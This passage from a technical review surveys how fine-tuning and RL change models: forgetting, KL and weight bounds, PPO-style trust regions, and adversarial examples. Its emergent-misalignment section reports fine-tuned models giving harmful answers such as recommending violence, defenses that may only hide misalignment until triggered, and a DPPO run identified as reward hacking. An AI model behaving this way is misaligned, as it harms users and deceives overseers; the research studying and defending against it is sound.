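Later experiments partly support this account. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) also found that RL forgets less than SFT, using models of up to eight billion parameters from two families. However, the correlation between KL and forgetting was only 0.52 (R² = 0.27 for a linear fit). One small Llama model lost 34.6 points on other tasks at a KL of 39, but only 24.2 points at a KL of 1,255 after training on a different task. The researchers estimated each KL from only 100 examples. Removing the KL penalty from RL made little difference in most of their tests, and they attribute RL's advantage to training on the model's own current answers.

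RL does not always protect old skills either. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found severe forgetting under RL when models that read both images and text were trained on five tasks in succession, including navigation, geometry and financial charts. *CFA* (2026) shows that the amount of forgetting depends heavily on the task. After a four-billion-parameter model was trained with RL on navigation, its worst loss on any one benchmark was one or two percent, but after training on medical questions or puzzles, the worst loss was between 25.0% and 38.9%.

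Luo and colleagues argue that a KL penalty computed on the new task's prompts uses the wrong prompts, because forgetting is a change in the model's answers to old prompts. They prove that accuracy on an old task can fall by at most √(HK/2), where H is the maximum number of tokens in an answer and K is the average KL per token on the old task's prompts. For answers of up to 1,000 tokens, this bound guarantees a loss of at most ten percentage points only if K is no more than 0.00002 nats. In their experiments, the usual penalty on the new task's prompts slowed learning and did not reliably improve retention across model sizes.

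Their remedy limits changes to the model's weights. After each task, the method marks the weights that moved most within each matrix, on the assumption that these matter most to the task. During later tasks, it penalizes movement of the marked weights, measured by L1 distance. With this penalty, the four-billion-parameter model averaged 67.3% accuracy across all five tasks at the end of training, compared with 55.9% for the best RL method without it. Marking the same number of weights at random gave only 56.2%, so the benefit came from choosing the right weights.

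The choice of distance mattered nearly as much, since penalizing the L2 distance of the correctly chosen weights gave 57.4%. A squared L2 penalty is the same for moving 10,000 weights by 0.001 each as for moving one weight by 0.1, while an L1 penalty is 100 times as large for the many small moves. Luo and colleagues think that many such small changes together cause forgetting. Even with their best version, accuracy on RealworldQA, a test with everyday photographs, fell from 68.2% before training to 49.4%, although the average over eleven outside benchmarks rose.

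In a smaller study, *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) found that an RL model kept more of its old abilities than an SFT model despite a larger KL from the base, which casts doubt on whether closeness in outputs is what preserves old skills. They suggest that RL preserves the internal components behind those abilities. The result comes from one three-billion-parameter model, and the RL run started from the SFT model, so it is hard to say what either method would have done by itself. Overall, the evidence still favors KL over raw weight distance as a predictor of forgetting, but it does not support the universal law that ParityMNIST suggested.

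### Emergent misalignment under a rank limit

Besides making a model forget abilities, fine-tuning can teach it to behave badly well outside the subject of its training. In the original demonstration, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as recommending violence as a quick way to make money. They called this *emergent misalignment*. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines it more strictly. Fine-tuning must increase bad behavior in both prompts and content outside the training domain, and a general loss of ability must not explain the increase.

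Limiting an adapter to rank 1, the lowest possible rank, does not prevent emergent misalignment. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments by Turner, Soligo and others that produced it with rank-1 adapters in only a few layers, in models as small as half a billion parameters. Domingues and colleagues cite the same work as producing it with a single rank-1 adapter. A rank-1 update depends on one number computed from a layer's input, but if that number is large for nearly every prompt, the update affects nearly every answer.

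A limit on distance might even make misalignment broader. Kaczér and colleagues cite a finding by Soligo and others that becoming broadly misaligned takes a smaller weight change than becoming misaligned only on the training topic. If that holds generally, a tight limit could favor broad misalignment over narrow misalignment when the training data is harmful.

Kaczér and colleagues compared several defenses that a company could apply while customers fine-tune its models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with rank-32 adapters on four datasets containing insecure code or subtly bad legal, medical or security advice. The defenses were:

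- a KL penalty toward the original model, computed on the training examples;
- a penalty on feature distance, meaning the squared change in internal activations at every fifth layer;
- a persona vector, which pushes the activations toward an "evil" direction during training so that the weights do not have to move that way;
- an inoculation prompt, which tells the model during training to be malicious, so that it may learn to misbehave only when told to;
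- interleaving, which mixes in 5% of harmless examples, selected in the best version because misaligned models find them much less likely than the original model does.

Another language model then judged the answers to 24 general questions and to questions from the training domain. These are averages over the four datasets:

| Defense | Misaligned answers, general questions | Misaligned answers, training domain | Incoherent answers, general questions |
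|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| Feature-distance penalty | 18.8% | 36.0% | 17.8% |
| Persona vector | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% |
| Selected interleaving | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

Kaczér and colleagues count a high figure in the middle column as a success, because they use narrow bad behavior as a stand-in for whatever a customer legitimately wants the model to learn, which a defense should not block. By that standard, the KL penalty blocked about half of the intended learning along with most of the unintended learning. The feature-distance penalty changed almost nothing in either column, so it may hardly have constrained the model at the strength they chose.

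The KL penalty can reduce accuracy much more when the new task contradicts what the model has already learned. In one test, the model had to do algebra with the meanings of the operators swapped. It solved between 30% and 38% of the problems after ordinary fine-tuning, and at most 1% after fine-tuning with the KL penalty. On questions in Faroese, which the base model could not answer, the penalty did no harm (44.6% correct, against 41.6% without it). In RL on mathematics, the penalty lowered accuracy from 90.7% to 87.7%, while the persona vector prevented any improvement over the 66.3% the model scored before RL.

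The defenses differ little in how much computation they need. The KL penalty requires one more pass through the model with the adapter switched off, and preparing the persona vector takes less than an hour on one GPU. Interleaving adds 5% to the training data, and selecting the examples requires scoring a large collection once with several models.

Kaczér and colleagues ran each setting in the table once, so small differences between the defenses mean little. Domingues and colleagues report that measured rates shift with the questions, the judge and the cutoff scores. They add that existing defenses reduce emergent misalignment without eliminating it and that some only hide it until a particular context brings it out. Kaczér and colleagues, citing Soligo and others, also note a weakness in the KL result, since a little more training without the penalty is enough to bring back the broad misalignment.

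### When low rank helps

Low-rank updates often reduce forgetting in practice. Biderman and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama model on programming and mathematics. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) usually learned less than full fine-tuning but preserved more of the model's performance on other tasks. Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025), in *Tina*, suggest why the loss in learning can be small. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning and LoRA, using about nine dollars of computing, and raised its score on a mathematics competition from 23.3% to 43.3%. They hypothesize that LoRA mainly adapts the model to the format of good reasoning and leaves its knowledge largely intact.

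This tendency weakens under heavy optimization of a flawed reward. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found that image generators fine-tuned through LoRA still collapsed to nearly identical pictures. A user can partly undo this after training by scaling down the adapter, which gives the weights θ₀ + s(θ\* − θ₀), where θ₀ is the base weights, θ\* is the fine-tuned weights, and s is between 0 and 1.

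Jena and colleagues show that this is equivalent to a penalty on weight changes, provided the training loss is close to a quadratic bowl around θ\*. Let the matrix H describe how steeply the loss curves in each direction. Adding a penalty of strength λ gives the objective

(θ − θ\*)ᵀH(θ − θ\*) + λ(θ − θ₀)ᵀH(θ − θ₀)

and setting its derivative to zero gives θ = θ₀ + (θ\* − θ₀)/(1 + λ), so s = 1/(1 + λ). Halving the adapter corresponds to λ = 1. Because H appears in the penalty, movement costs most in the directions where the loss curves most. Scaling is also cheap, whereas each setting of a KL penalty required a new training run of 32 GPU hours. The bowl has to extend all the way back to θ₀, though, which is a strong assumption for a model that has changed a lot.

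### Weight limits that do bound the outputs

A limit on weights becomes a real bound on outputs when it accounts for the gain of every layer. If an update to one layer has spectral norm δ, it changes that layer's output by at most δ times the length of the layer's input. Every later layer then multiplies the change by at most its own spectral norm (ReLU adds no gain). Take a network of L such layers without constant terms, each with spectral norm at most s before the update. Replacing the layers one at a time and adding up the changes gives

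change in output ≤ [(s + δ)ᴸ − sᴸ] × length of the input

For ten layers with s = 1, δ = 0.01 and an input of length 1, the output can change by at most 0.105. With s = 2, the same updates can change the output by up to 52, because each of the nine later layers can double a change made in the first.

This also removes the problem with rescaling. For two layers with norms s₁ and s₂, and small updates of size δ₁ and δ₂, the bound is approximately

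s₁s₂ × (δ₁/s₁ + δ₂/s₂) × length of the input

Multiplying one layer by 1,000 and dividing the other by 1,000 leaves s₁s₂ unchanged, so a limit on the *relative* change in each layer allows the same changes in s₁s₂ before and after the rescaling.

Engineers can build such limits into training. The Muon optimizer makes the singular values of each update roughly equal, so the spectral norm of every step is known in advance. Newhouse and colleagues trained their Lipschitz-bounded transformers by combining Muon with caps on the norms of the weights themselves. If every layer's norm stays at or below 1 throughout training, the bound simplifies to Lδ, or 0.1 in the ten-layer example.

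That bound can be nearly exact. In a linear network whose layers only rotate their inputs, turning each of ten layers by another 0.01 radians in the same plane changes an output of length 1 by almost exactly 0.1. The bound is looser when layers have larger norms or amplify different directions. A change in an early layer passes through most of the same layers as a change in the input, so for Newhouse and colleagues' most accurate language model, with its bound of 10²⁶⁴, a guarantee about weight changes would be about as useless as the one about inputs. Only their much less accurate version, with a bound of 10, would give a meaningful guarantee.

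Even a tight bound on a network's raw scores leaves room for considerable drift over a long text. A language model converts one score per token into probabilities. If an update changes the scores by amounts g, none larger than η in either direction, then the KL at that token is

KL = ∫₀¹ t Varₜ(g) dt ≤ η²/2

where Varₜ(g) is the variance of g when the model has made a fraction t of the change. The inequality holds because a quantity confined to the range from −η to η has a variance of at most η². For η = 0.1 this allows 0.005 nats per token and up to 5 nats over 1,000 tokens. That is more than the 3.7 nats it took, in the earlier example, to bring a rare word from 1% of texts to 64%.

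To keep the KL for the whole text to at most 0.005 nats, and so the TV to at most 0.05, η must stay below about 0.003. In the ten-layer network with norms of at most 1 and an input of length 1, each layer's update would need a spectral norm below 0.0003. Such a guarantee would rule out even the mildest of Chen and colleagues' RL runs, which had a KL of 0.4 and lowered the model's performance on other tasks by only half a point.

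## Limits on each policy update in reinforcement learning

A robot's policy might draw the force of each push from a Gaussian distribution, and a training update might move the mean of that distribution by 0.1. If the standard deviation σ is 1, the robot behaves almost exactly as before. If σ is 0.01, the old and new policies almost never choose the same force. For two Gaussians with the same standard deviation,

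KL = (change in mean)²/(2σ²)

so the first update costs 0.005 nats and the second costs 50, although both move the mean equally far.

In reinforcement learning, the control variable is the policy's weights, and the outcome is its distribution over actions or tokens. The difference between constraining one and constraining the other matters because the policy generates its own training data. It produces a batch of actions or texts, a reward function scores them, and the optimizer usually makes several updates from that batch. After the first update, the batch comes from an outdated policy. A *trust region* is the set of new policies close enough to the old one for estimates made with the old one to hold. The limits in this section apply to the distance from the policy that generated the latest batch, which is usually no longer the base model.

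### Steps measured by output change

For small changes, a single matrix gives the KL divergence of any update. Let θ be the weights and d the change in them. Expanding the new log-probabilities to second order and averaging over outputs of the old policy gives

KL(π_θ‖π_θ₊d) ≈ −dᵀE[∇ log π_θ] − ½ dᵀE[∇² log π_θ] d

The first term is zero because the probabilities always sum to one. In the second, the average of the second derivatives equals −F, where

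F = E[∇ log π_θ (∇ log π_θ)ᵀ]

is the *Fisher matrix*. Therefore

KL ≈ ½ dᵀFd

The Fisher matrix measures how much the outputs change when the weights move in a given direction. For the mean of a Gaussian, it is 1/σ², which gives the formula above.

Ordinary gradient ascent takes the direction that raises the reward fastest per unit of distance in the weights. The *natural gradient* takes the direction that raises it fastest per unit of change in the outputs. If g is the gradient of the reward, maximizing gᵀd while holding ½dᵀFd at κ nats gives the step

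d = √(2κ/(gᵀF⁻¹g)) F⁻¹g

With κ = 0.005, the robot's mean can move by 0.1 when σ is 1, but only by 0.001 when σ is 0.01. This limit also solves the rescaling problem from the previous section, because two networks that compute the same function with differently scaled weights now get the same change in outputs, at least for small steps.

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), or TRPO, turned this idea into a practical algorithm. It replaces the estimated reward with a linear approximation and the KL with the quadratic approximation. *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) shows that this is equivalent to taking a natural-gradient step. A large network's Fisher matrix F is too big to store, so TRPO finds F⁻¹g iteratively, using only products of F with a vector. It then measures the actual KL and shortens the step if it exceeds the limit.

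The check is necessary because the quadratic formula is inaccurate for larger changes. If the Gaussian's standard deviation shrinks from 1 to 0.1, the formula gives 0.81 nats, but the true KL from the old policy to the new one is 47. The formula can also overestimate the KL. In the earlier example of an odd picture whose probability rose from 0.001 to 0.1, the quadratic approximation in the probabilities is half the chi-squared divergence, or 4.9 nats, while the true KL is 0.37.

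### What a small update guarantees

TRPO was also meant to guarantee that an update would not make the policy worse. The optimizer can estimate the new policy's performance from the old policy's data by weighting each action by how much more or less likely it has become. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* proves that the true performance is at least this estimate minus a constant times the largest KL divergence between the two policies in any state. An update that raises this lower bound must therefore raise the true performance.

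The practical algorithm differs from the theorem in two ways. It caps the KL divergence instead of subtracting a penalty, which allows larger steps, and it caps the average over sampled states because nobody can check the maximum over all states. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later proved that a cap on the average still limits how much performance can fall in one update. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the original guarantee holds with the two policies in either order in the KL divergence, because Pinsker's inequality does too.

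The original bound also relies on discounting, which counts later rewards for less, and it becomes infinite without it. Language models usually get one undiscounted reward for a whole text, so Qi and colleagues derived a version for that case. Let J be the expected reward, L the improvement estimated from the old policy's texts, T the maximum number of tokens, ξ the largest absolute reward, and D the largest per-token TV in any context. Then

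J(π) − J(π_old) ≥ L(π) − 2ξT(T − 1)D²

The estimate L adds up the effects of changing one token at a time while the old policy generates the rest. The penalty accounts for interactions between these changes, which L omits. A text of T tokens has T(T − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair contributes an error of at most 4ξD².

With 1,000 tokens, a D of 0.001, and rewards between −1 and 1, the penalty is 2 × 1,000 × 999 × 0.000001, or about 2. This equals the full range of the reward, so the bound cannot rule out a fall from the best possible score to the worst. Reducing the penalty to 0.02 would require a D of about 0.0001.

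Qi and colleagues prove a second bound, in which the penalty is 4ξ times the sum of the per-token TVs, averaged over texts from the old policy. If every token shifts by 0.001, this penalty is 4, which is larger than the first bound's. But if only one token in each text shifts, by 0.005, the second penalty is 0.02 while the first is about 50. The second bound is therefore useful when an update changes only a few tokens.

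### How PPO clips an update

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced PPO, which needs no Fisher matrix. For each token that the old policy wrote, PPO computes the ratio

r = π(token)/π_old(token)

and an advantage A, which is positive if the result was better than expected and negative if it was worse. GRPO, a popular variant for language models, bases A on the difference between an answer's reward and the average reward of several answers to the same prompt. The optimizer then maximizes the average over tokens of

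min(rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

where "clip" moves any value outside the interval to its nearest end, and ε is typically 0.2.

Suppose that A is 1. At the start of the update, r is 1. As the token becomes more likely, the expression rises with r up to 1.2 and then stays constant, so the token's gradient is zero and the optimizer gains nothing by raising the probability further. If A is −1, the same happens once r has fallen to 0.8. With A = 1 and r = 0.5, the minimum is 0.5 rather than the clipped 0.8, so the optimizer can still correct the drop by raising the probability.

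Clipping removes the incentive to push r outside the interval, but it does not keep r inside. Every ratio starts at 1, where clipping has no effect, so one large step can carry r well past 1.2. The token's own gradient is then zero, so it cannot bring r back, and gradients from similar tokens can push r out further because all tokens share the same weights. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) proves that a ratio already outside the interval can move farther away, and reports ratios above 4.

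Even if PPO kept every sampled token's ratio inside the interval, the KL divergence could still be infinite. Suppose the old policy writes "red" with probability 0.5 and "green" and "blue" with probability 0.25 each, and the batch contains only "red". The new policy could write "green" half the time and never write "blue". The ratio for "red" would still be 1, but the TV would be 0.25 and the KL from the old policy to the new one would be infinite. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) also reports that clipping doesn't bound the KL, but adds that the TV would be bounded if the ratios actually stayed between 0.5 and 2.

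### Large ratios and large shifts

Qi and colleagues argue that the ratio is a particularly poor measure for language models, which choose among tens of thousands of tokens, most of them very unlikely. They compare two changes:

| Change in one token's probability | Ratio | Probability moved | KL from old to new (nats) | PPO with ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.99 to 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.18 | Allows it |
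| From 0.0001 to 0.01 | 100 | 0.0099 | 0.009 | Blocks any further rise |

PPO allows the change that moves about 19 times as much probability. A limit on every token's ratio would have caught it, because the combined probability of the other tokens rises from 0.01 to 0.20, a factor of 20. But PPO checks only the ratios of sampled tokens, and the old policy samples the common token 99% of the time, so PPO nearly always checks a ratio that is within its limit.

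How serious the second change is depends on what the limit is for. At a single position, it hardly affects the accuracy of the estimates. But if it happened at every position, the token would appear in most long texts, like the rare word in the earlier example. Someone worried about a rare and harmful output might prefer PPO's ratio limit, because it slows this kind of growth in a token's probability, which barely changes TV.

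### DPPO's divergence mask

Qi and colleagues propose an alternative called Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO). It discards a token's gradient only if the divergence D between the old and new distributions at that position exceeds a threshold δ and the update would push the token's probability farther from its old value. The second condition holds when A is positive and r is above 1, or when A is negative and r is below 1.

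Computing D over the whole vocabulary at every position would take too much memory, so DPPO uses one of two approximations. The *Binary* version distinguishes only the sampled token from everything else, which reduces TV to |π(token) − π_old(token)|. The *Top-K* version tracks the 20 most likely tokens and the sampled one, and groups the rest as "other". Grouping tokens can only lower the measured divergence, so both versions give lower bounds on the true value. In the "red" example, the Binary divergence would be zero. The Top-K version misses little in practice, because the top 20 tokens held 99.4% of the probability at the start of one training run and 99.9% after 100 steps. The two versions trained models about equally well.

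Whether DPPO blocks an update depends on the threshold as well as the measure. In the 0.99-to-0.80 example, a TV limit of 0.15 blocks a further fall. The change of 0.19 would pass under the TV limit of 0.2 that Qi and colleagues used in most of their larger experiments, but their KL limit of 0.05 would block it.

DPPO was tested for stability on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so a sound method should approach 100% accuracy on them. DPPO came close, but two methods without a trust region eventually collapsed, even at a very low learning rate. Part of the cause is that training systems use one program to generate text quickly and another to compute gradients, and rounding errors make the two assign slightly different probabilities even with identical weights. This mismatch grew until training failed. DPPO also collapsed when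 it measured distance from the gradient program's probabilities for the old policy instead of the probabilities used to generate the text.

Qi and colleagues stabilized an unstable training method by blocking at most 0.5% of its updates, those in which a token from a poorly scoring answer had a probability that had already fallen by more than 0.5. A cutoff of 0.8 did not stabilize training. The theoretical guarantee does not explain why the 0.5 cutoff worked, because a shift of 0.5 is 5,000 times the D of 0.0001 that would make the guarantee useful for a text of 1,000 tokens.

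In five larger experiments, with models of up to 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster and scored higher on mathematics competitions than a GRPO baseline, which collapsed in one of the experiments. Qi and colleagues also trained a four-billion-parameter model using a learned reward model and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge compares its answers with those of a reference model. Its length-adjusted win rate was 59.4% before training, 77.1% after GRPO and 80.9% after DPPO.

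DPPO probably learns quickly in part because it restricts updates to rare tokens less than GRPO does. When Qi and colleagues removed GRPO's clip only for tokens with a probability below 0.1, GRPO learned considerably faster. The tokens that GRPO clipped most often included numerals, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Since", which often matter to a chain of reasoning.

### What the other 2026 methods dispute

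Methods that appeared around the same time differ from PPO, and partly from DPPO, in what they measure, what they do once the limit is exceeded, and how they determine whether an update is making matters worse.

*BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the clip but makes its width depend on the token's old probability p. A fixed ε of 0.2 allows a token with probability 0.08 to rise by only 0.016. Allowing it to rise by 0.4 would require an ε of 5, which would not limit a token with probability 0.8. BandPO therefore sets a limit δ on a divergence and calculates the highest and lowest ratios of new to old probability that any distribution within that limit could give the token. These ratios are 1 ± δ/p for TV and 1 ± √(δ(1 − p)/p) for chi-squared. KL has no such formula, so the program has to search for the ratios or look them up in a table.

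BandPO and DPPO are similar despite their different descriptions. With TV, BandPO's interval 1 ± δ/p contains exactly the changes that DPPO's Binary mask allows. The two methods also allow the same changes with KL measured from the old policy to the new one, and both papers use a KL limit of 0.05.

*Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization for Efficient LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) limits the average of (r − 1)² over a batch instead of checking each token separately. This average estimates the chi-squared divergence, and half of it approximates the KL divergence for small policy changes. The method subtracts λ(r − 1)² from the objective, so a token with a large ratio receives a larger penalty but still contributes a gradient. With the paper's λ of 0.04 and an advantage of 1, the objective increases with r until r reaches 13.5.

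In *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate KL as r − 1 − ln r, which requires only the sampled token's probability ratio r. They prove that capping this estimate is the same as clipping r to an interval that extends farther above 1 than below it. For example, a cap of 0.0231 keeps r between 0.80 and 1.23. Their method takes as little computation as PPO, but it depends only on the ratio, so it can't distinguish a large shift in probability from a small one with the same ratio.

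The choice of measure makes an enormous difference to rare tokens. The table gives the point at which each rule starts to block further movement:

| Rule and threshold | A token at 99% can fall to | A token at 0.01% can rise to |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio, 0.2 (PPO) | 79.2% | 0.012% |
| Single-token KL estimate, 0.0231 | 79.2% | 0.012% |
| TV, 0.15 (DPPO) | 84.0% | 15.0% |
| KL, 0.05 (DPPO and BandPO) | 92.2% | 4.9% |
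| Chi-squared, 0.1 (a BandPO option) | 95.9% | 0.33% |

The chi-squared rule is the strictest for the common token and, among the three divergences, also for the rare one.

Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, accept DPPO's measure but object to its on-off mask. A tiny change in D can switch a token's gradient from full strength to nothing, and nothing draws the policy back once it is outside. They adapt a smooth penalty from *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024), which had applied it to the ratio. Their method, DRPO, multiplies each token's gradient by

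1 − |π(token) − π_old(token)|/δ

when the update pushes the probability away from its old value, and replaces the minus sign with a plus when the update brings it back. The multiplier shrinks to zero at the limit and becomes negative beyond it, which reverses the update. They reject penalties on the ratio because these can grow without bound for rare tokens, and tokens with a probability of at most 0.01 made up 7.8% of their sample.

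DRPO matched or beat the other methods in all six settings. Training with no limit sometimes did nearly as well but lost accuracy in three of the six, falling from 25% to 17% in the worst case. However, the reported threshold for DRPO is 12.5, and a probability can't change by more than 1. If that threshold is the δ in the formula, the multiplier stayed between 0.92 and 1.08 and never reversed an update. DRPO's gain would then come from keeping gradients that DPPO discards, rather than from pulling the policy back.

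Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL*, dispute DPPO's test of direction. Suppose that "red", "green" and "blue" have gone from probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 to 0.8, 0.12 and 0.08, and that the next update would raise "green". DPPO treats this as a move away from the old policy because "green" is already above its old probability. But raising "green" takes probability mostly from "red", which has grown far too much, so the KL falls. Zhou and colleagues calculate whether the KL will rise or fall from

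(π_k − μ_k) + Σᵢ πᵢ(μᵢ − πᵢ)

where k is the sampled token, π is the new policy and μ is the old one. Here the result is 0.02 − 0.217 = −0.197, so raising "green" reduces the KL.

The correction seldom changes the test's result. In batches of 1,024 responses, an average of 1,435 tokens lay outside the limit, and the two tests gave different results for about 82 of them. Among the updates for those tokens, 34.2% of the ones the new test kept increased the divergence, compared with 36.9% of the ones DPPO's test kept. The new test did better in 38 of 61 batches. Zhou and colleagues call the effect modest, although their models also scored higher after full training runs. The two tests are identical with DPPO's Binary KL, so the correction affects only the Top-K version.

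### The case for clipping

PPO needs only one comparison and the probability of each sampled token, which the training program computes anyway. TRPO has to solve a constrained optimization problem at every update, which *Simple Policy Optimization* describes as highly inefficient for large tasks. Clipping has also worked at very large scale. Li and colleagues, who want to replace it, list its use in strategy games, character animation and robot control, and call it the default for RL on language models.

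Simple adjustments to the clip recover much of what its rivals gain. Clip-Higher raises only the upper end of the interval, typically to 1.28, which gives rare tokens a little more room. BandPO beat ordinary clipping by between 2.4 and 4.4 points on average across three mathematics competitions, depending on the model, but it beat Clip-Higher by only 0.8 to 3.1. The ratio-variance method shows even less advantage when both methods train on fresh data:

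| Average score on five mathematics benchmarks | Clip-Higher | Ratio variance, fresh data | Ratio variance, reused data |
|---|---|---|---|
| openPangu-Embedded-1B | 28.0 | 27.8 | 28.2 |
| openPangu-Embedded-7B | 57.5 | 57.6 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 30.9 | 29.5 | 34.2 |

Its one clear gain came from reusing older data, which clipping tends to discard because the ratios have drifted outside the interval.

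Still, saving computation is no longer a reason to prefer PPO's clip to DPPO's Binary mask, which subtracts the same two probabilities that the clip divides. The evidence that the mask is more stable is fairly strong for low-precision training and for large models that route each token through only some of their weights, because clipped methods repeatedly collapsed in those settings. But the groups that proposed the new methods ran all these comparisons, mostly on competition mathematics, and the papers on DPPO, DRPO and predictive masks share several authors.

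### Many small updates

All these limits reset with each batch, because the updated policy generates the next batch and becomes the new point of comparison. If a Gaussian's mean moves by 0.1 standard deviations in the same direction 100 times, each update has a KL of 0.005 nats, and these sum to 0.5. But the mean ends up 10 standard deviations from where it started, so the KL between the final and original distributions is 50 nats. KL adds up over the tokens of one text, but it grows with the square of the number of repeated updates in one direction. If each update moved the mean up or down at random, the expected KL from the original would be only 0.5 nats.

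Limits on other measures also allow large changes to accumulate. Even if every ratio stayed at or below 1.2, a token's probability could rise from 0.0001 to 0.91 in 50 updates. With a TV limit of 0.15, seven updates would be enough for the same rise. A per-update limit can bound the total change only if it is small enough for the planned number of updates. For the Gaussian's mean to stay within 0.5 nats after 1,000 updates in the same direction, the limit would have to be 0.0000005 nats per update.

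A proxy reward can supply this kind of steady push. In the AlpacaEval experiment, DPPO's average score from the reward model rose from 51.3 at step 150 to 70.3 at step 450, but the later versions of the model did worse on AlpacaEval. DPPO's mask was in place throughout, and Qi and colleagues identify the result as reward hacking.

Many training objectives contain two limits. The version of GRPO that Li and colleagues start from clips each update relative to the previous policy and also subtracts a KL penalty relative to a fixed reference model. Only the penalty depends on where training began. *Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization for Efficient LLM Fine-tuning* omits this penalty, as did the RL runs in which Shenfeld and colleagues found little forgetting. Training without the penalty therefore doesn't always damage old skills much, but a clip or mask on each update doesn't stop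 drift from the starting model from accumulating.

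## Limits on changes to a model's input

In image classification, the picture's pixel values are the control variable, and the predicted class is the outcome. An *adversarial example* is a picture deliberately altered to make a classifier misclassify it. The alteration can be too small for a person to notice, because the attacker searches for the direction in which a small change affects the classifier's output most.

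Researchers usually limit the alteration in one of two ways. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ cap of ε lets each value change by at most ε. The usual caps are 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 for ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. An ℓ2 cap limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. A cap of 1 allows one value to move across its whole range, or 1,000 values to move by about 8/255 each. Both caps stand in for the requirement that a person should still see the same thing in the picture, which is much harder to write down.

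### How tiny changes add up

A change of 1/255 per value is the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argue that a classifier has no good reason to react to anything finer, and then show why even a linear one does. A linear classifier computes a score by multiplying each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adding up the results. Under an ℓ∞ cap, the most damaging change moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, which shifts the score by

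ε Σ|wᵢ| = ε × m × n

where n is the number of inputs and m is the average absolute weight. A 224 × 224 color picture has 150,528 inputs. With m = 0.01 and ε = 1/255, the shift is 0.01 × 150,528/255, or about 5.9. If the score is the log-odds of one class against another, that is enough to take a probability from 95% to 5%.

The cap on the change to each input stays the same as pictures get larger, but the largest possible shift in the weighted sum of the inputs grows in proportion to n, the number of inputs. Random changes mostly cancel out. If every weight has size 0.01 and the signs of the changes are random, the typical shift is only 0.015, nearly 400 times smaller than the largest possible shift.

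For a neural network, the gradient of the loss takes the place of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues changed every pixel by 0.25 according to the gradient's sign on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, which people can still read after the change. One network's error rate rose to 89.4%, and its average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. Training on random noise of the same size hardly helped, leaving the error rate at 86.2% or 90.4% depending on the kind of noise. Training on the adversarial examples, called adversarial training, reduced it to 17.9%.

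Arithmetic proves that a linear model with enough inputs can be fragile, but whether real networks fail for this reason is less certain. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that a network is linear between a picture and its adversarial version. The two pictures lay in different linear regions, and the network was less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. This rules out the strict form of the explanation, although many small effects can still add up when the network's response is not linear.

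A newer account concerns the size of the region that a network assigns to each class. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) adjusted images of random noise until a network put each one in a given class with more than 90% confidence. They then estimated how many independent directions the resulting images varied in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, the estimate was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. For CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, it was more than 135,000 out of 150,528, and was no lower for a prompt of meaningless letters than for "a photo of a bedroom".

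If a class region extends in almost every direction, any starting point should be close to some image that the network assigns to that class. Consistent with this, among 18 networks, those that better withstood adversarial changes had lower-dimensional class regions. However, the dimension estimates partly reflect the sampling method, because random noise already varies in every direction and each search stopped as soon as it succeeded. The geometry also gives only loose support. In a toy model with CIFAR-10's dimensions, the squared distance to a class region falls from about 500 to about 50 as the region gains dimensions, but the 8/255 cap allows a squared distance of at most 3.

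### Changes inside the cap that people notice

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) shows that stability can itself be a fault. Its first example is a classifier that answers "cat" to every picture, which is perfectly stable under any cap on input changes. Another is a digit classifier that first turns every pixel below 0.5 black and every other pixel white. Most MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1, so changes smaller than about 0.5 rarely affect its answer. But someone could turn a 1 into a 4 by adding gray strokes with a brightness of 0.49. A person would see a 4, but the classifier would turn the added strokes black and give the same answer as before.

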